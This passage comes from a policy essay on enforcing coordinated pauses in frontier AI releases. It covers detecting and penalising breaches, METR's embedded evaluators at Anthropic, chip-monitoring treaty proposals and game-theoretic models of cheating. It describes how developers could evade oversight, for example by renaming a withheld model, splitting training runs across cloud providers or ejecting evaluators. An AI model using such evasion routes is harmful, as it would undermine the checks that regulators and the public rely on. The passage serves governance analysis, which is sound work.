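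D's government might also have reasons to wait. A model that can break into American companies' networks can also break into networks in D's country, and anyone there can download it. A could offer that country's software makers the same early access to its withheld model that software makers at home get. But A would have to trust them not to misuse or copy the model, which would be hard while it accuses companies there of distillation.

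Payments could persuade the remaining developers to wait. If D's new model would bring in an extra $20 million a month, withholding it from month 4 to month 9 would cost D $100 million. If A and B each value a month of delay at $100 million, as in the earlier example, those five months are worth $1 billion to them together. They could cover D's loss and keep 90 per cent of the benefit. But a company that pays a competitor to keep a product off the market risks an antitrust case, so a public fund like the ozone treaty's would be safer. The fund would also have to avoid rewarding developers for threatening to publish.

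D may value chips more than cash. Members could license the 38,000 chips it wants on condition that it tests every model before publication and observes any pause, and they could withdraw later licences if it broke the terms. But D could use the chips to catch up, so each licence would reduce the lead that lets members pause without outsiders overtaking them.

Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls preserves the margin for a short pause but withholds the inducement most likely to persuade D to agree to a long one.

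## Detecting breaches and setting penalties

If a developer breaks a release pause by putting a withheld model on public sale, its rivals will know within hours. It could instead let a few clients use the model under a confidentiality agreement or, if the pause also covers internal use and training, use the model internally to build the next one. These breaches are much harder to detect, and a penalty deters only developers that think they may be caught.

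### What outsiders can see

Hypothetical developer A could disguise even a public release by offering its withheld model under an older model's name and calling the change a routine update. Outside testers could expose this by repeating the hacking test. If a service succeeded in 15 of 100 attempts in December and 58 of 100 in February, its customers are no longer using the December model.

Private access is harder to police because a sensible pause would allow some of it so that defenders can fix flaws. An inspector would have to distinguish a bank using the model to repair its own systems from one that is only buying a better product.

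Internal use of a model leaves almost no trace outside the company. A large training run uses so many chips and so much electricity that suppliers will probably notice it, but they can't tell which model the developer is training.

### Five ways to check

The table compares five ways of checking for breaches. All the costs are invented, and the cost of chip monitoring assumes $100 a year for each chip in the developer's largest run.

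| Means | What it can detect | Yearly cost to A | Yearly cost to C | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal use, training and undeclared models | $3 million for six people | $1 million for two people | The developer restricts or ends their access |
| Audits | Differences between a developer's promises and its records | $2 million | $500,000 | Auditors miss what happens between visits |
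| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know about | $200,000 | $50,000 | Few people know, or they fear dismissal |
| Cloud records | Large training runs on rented chips | Nothing, if A owns its data centres | $50,000 | Customers split a run between providers |
| Chip monitoring | Large training runs | $32 million | $960,000 | It misses small runs and private sales |

All five together would cost A about 0.09 per cent of its revenue and C about 2.6 per cent. A would worry more about leaks, since evaluators and auditors see secrets that rivals would pay for.

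Developers usually have their models tested before a release, so a pause on releases could also stop the tests. Audits on a fixed schedule avoid this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment that METR designed to repeat periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. But the participants decided which non-public information METR could publish.

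Relying on whistleblowers costs little, but it protects the public better against large developers than small ones. Suppose that everyone who knows about a breach has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people at A know, the chance that at least one reports it is 98 per cent. If ten people at C know, it is 18 per cent. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers, mainly staff who work on serious safety risks. C falls below the law's computing threshold, so its staff would have to rely on general employment law.

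Cloud records work better against small developers, which rent most of their chips. C's largest run would appear as an order for 9,600 chips over 90 days. C could hide it by renting 3,200 chips from each of three providers, unless the providers compared records. The records are also little help in detecting a breach of a release pause, because serving a finished model to a dozen clients takes far fewer chips than training it.

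### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic began embedded evaluation within about a month of Amodei's September essay describing it. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

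CNA reports that METR still has no access to Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without customer data, METR might not notice if Anthropic let a few clients use a withheld model during a release pause. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's most detailed findings about Anthropic, published on 5 November, came from an earlier, separate project that ran from 12 August to 29 October. That project produced METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The article also reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

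Knowing about unreleased models matters for detecting breaches, because an outsider who tests only released models can underestimate how fast a developer is advancing during a pause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR learned of these models and included them when it estimated how much Anthropic's development had accelerated. Partly for that reason, its estimate was 1.9 times, higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published.

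Evaluators can also say that a company has crossed a threshold before the company does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already reached the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. Anthropic had said only that it would soon publish its own analysis.

Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. By comparison, Anthropic had withheld five passages from a report on sabotage risks that METR (2026) reviewed in March. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the November redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development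 Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

His second reason is serious because a report that explained the acceleration could shorten every follower's lag. Redactions would do less damage in a pause, because METR would need to tell the other developers only that Anthropic had given a client access to a withheld model on a certain date, which reveals nothing about how to build it. The November project let Anthropic redact anything, so it did not test the narrower rules for the embedded team.

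Six people may not be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the six "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Checking compliance with a release pause would be a narrower task than judging all of Anthropic's safety work, but the six would still need enough time to follow up suspicious activity.

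Other developers have moved more slowly. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. The exercise covered only that system and did not give the testers lasting access to the company. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI have agreed to independent evaluations under the White House accord, which does not require embedded staff.

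Developers can also withdraw access that depends on their invitation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. A pause agreement should therefore treat removing evaluators as a breach in itself. Otherwise, a developer could remove them just before doing something they would report.

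### Computing limits in a draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, have proposed much stricter monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty led by the United States and China that sorts training runs into three tiers:

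- Above 1e24 FLOP: banned.
- Between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP: allowed only with approval and monitoring.
- Below 1e22 FLOP: free of any requirement.

Governments would find existing chips, track new ones and inspect the data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many start-ups and university laboratories.

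Unlike the coverage tests that use revenue, the draft has no exemption for small companies. All four invented developers would have to stop training frontier models, since even C's largest run was 30 times the upper limit. They could keep using the models they already had. A much smaller developer with 20 H100s would have to move the chips to a monitored facility. It would need approval to train a model with 1e23 FLOP, and inspectors would check that it used only permitted methods.

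The chip limit and the computing limits fit together fairly well. At 4e14 operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 1e22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 1e24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore complete an unapproved medium-sized run, but not a banned one in any useful time.

Better training methods would weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the chip limit from 16 to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, even one chip would exceed the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, which inspectors would enforce through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably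 only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say governments do not yet have the political will for it. A release pause could use the chip register without the training ban. The register would help estimate how close hypothetical developers C and D were to the danger threshold, but it would not show whether A had sold a withheld model.

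### When a breach pays

Let G be what a developer gains from a breach, p the probability that someone detects it, and F the penalty. A developer that cares only about money breaks the rules when the gain is greater than the expected penalty:

G > p × F

To deter a breach, the penalty has to exceed the developer's gain divided by the probability of detection. Suppose developers A and C each secretly sell a withheld model to selected clients. A would gain $3 billion, with a 0.9 probability of detection because so many people would know about the sale. C would gain $20 million, with a 0.25 probability of detection. The penalty would have to exceed about $3.3 billion for A and $80 million for C. Although C gains far less, its penalty would have to be 80 per cent of its annual revenue, compared with about 8 per cent for A.

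Existing laws set much lower maximum fines. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation by a large frontier developer. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

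| | Invented developer A | Invented developer C |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty needed | More than $3.3 billion | More than $80 million |
| EU AI Act | Up to $1.2 billion | Up to about $17 million |
| SB 53 (California) | Up to $1 million per violation | Not covered |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not covered |

The European fine would be too low for both developers even if detection were certain, because each would still gain more than it paid. In California, a court would have to find more than 3,300 separate violations to reach the fine needed to deter A. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had fines ten times higher, but these would still have been far too low.

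None of these laws punishes a breach of a coordinated pause as such. A developer that broke a pause would risk a fine only if it also broke its own published safety framework or defied an order from the Commission.

A developer caught breaching a pause may lose more than the fine. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and governments may cancel contracts. If A lost another $2.2 billion this way, the European maximum fine would be enough. C would probably lose less because it has fewer customers and less of a reputation.

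### Forcing a developer to withdraw a model

A rich developer can treat a fine as a cost of doing business and keep selling the model. An order to withdraw the model ends those sales, so the fine can be smaller.

Suppose A's $3 billion and C's $20 million would come in evenly over six months, and a regulator that detects a breach gets the model withdrawn after one month. If A is caught, it keeps only $500 million. Its expected gain is 0.9 × $500 million + 0.1 × $3 billion = $750 million, so a fine of more than $833 million would deter it, and the European maximum is high enough to allow that.

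For C, the same calculation lowers the necessary fine only from $80 million to about $63 million, because C expects to escape detection three times out of four and would then face no withdrawal order. Withdrawal is therefore most useful against breaches that regulators are likely to find quickly.

A penalty imposed after a developer has published open weights does almost nothing to reverse the release, because other people keep their copies and the developer keeps the reputation it gained. The penalty can only discourage the next developer.

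Withdrawal doesn't undo internal use either. If A has used a withheld model to build its successor, taking the older model off the market leaves A with what it learned. A regulator could order A to delete the successor too. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. Such an order might deter A more than a fine would, since the successor could be worth many billions.

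### When a developer cannot pay

If C has only $30 million left after paying its debts, that is the most it can lose to an $80 million fine. With a detection probability of 0.25, its expected loss is $7.5 million, well below its $20 million gain. Raising the fine to $800 million would not increase that expected loss.

Better detection would help, because C would no longer profit from a breach once the chance of detection exceeded two-thirds. The two embedded evaluators in the earlier table might achieve this for $1 million a year. If C could not afford even that, an industry fund could pay for the evaluators, as with the tests.

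Regulators could also demand a deposit in advance, but $80 million would tie up most of C's annual revenue and probably drive it out of business. Penalizing the managers would put less financial strain on C. Securities regulators can bar people from working as brokers, and a similar ban for AI executives would still apply if C's managers moved to another company. A cloud provider could also close C's accounts, which would hurt C even if it had little money.

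Even these threats may not deter a company that is about to run out of money. If C will otherwise close in three months, its owners have little left to lose, and a forbidden release might attract the customers or investors it needs to survive. Evaluators should therefore watch a developer more closely when its finances deteriorate.

### How a pause between countries becomes harder to police

No court can fine the United States or China for breaking a pause. If one government cheats, the other's main response is to resume development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long this threat can sustain an agreement.

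The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. At the start, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. Gan assumes that each country's computing power still doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but the later a follower starts a secret programme, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. The leading country therefore has less time to detect the programme and respond.

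Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over cooperating. If the other country finds out in time, both return to the race and the cheat's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. As with fines, the expected loss from being caught has to at least equal the gain from cheating, so the probability of detection has to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. The less time inspectors have to detect cheating, the harder they have to work to maintain that probability.

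| Month of the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the agreement no longer holds. Halving the cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If each country needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

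There is less time to detect a breach when rivals are more evenly matched. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original price of monitoring. By this reasoning, two American companies a couple of months apart would need closer monitoring than the United States and China.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates, because Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and monitoring costs. In the model, a follower also gains a decisive advantage by passing the paused leader, even though in Gan's own scenario the leader can resume after the full 36-month pause and still reach the most advanced level first. A 32 per cent chance of detection is only enough to make cheating unattractive, and a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in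 three.

The threat to resume development is not always credible. In one version, Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent in a 36-month joint pause. A leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would then rather keep waiting than start such a dangerous race. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, and the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

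Gan's model concerns a halt to development. In a release pause, the leader may already have a finished system that it could release within hours, so no inspector could give the others months of warning. Growing computing power would still bring followers to the danger threshold sooner than their initial lag suggested. Gan recommends either tightening detection standards over time or restarting earlier. For a release pause, the equivalent would be measuring the followers' progress every month or two and shortening the pause if they were catching up faster than expected.
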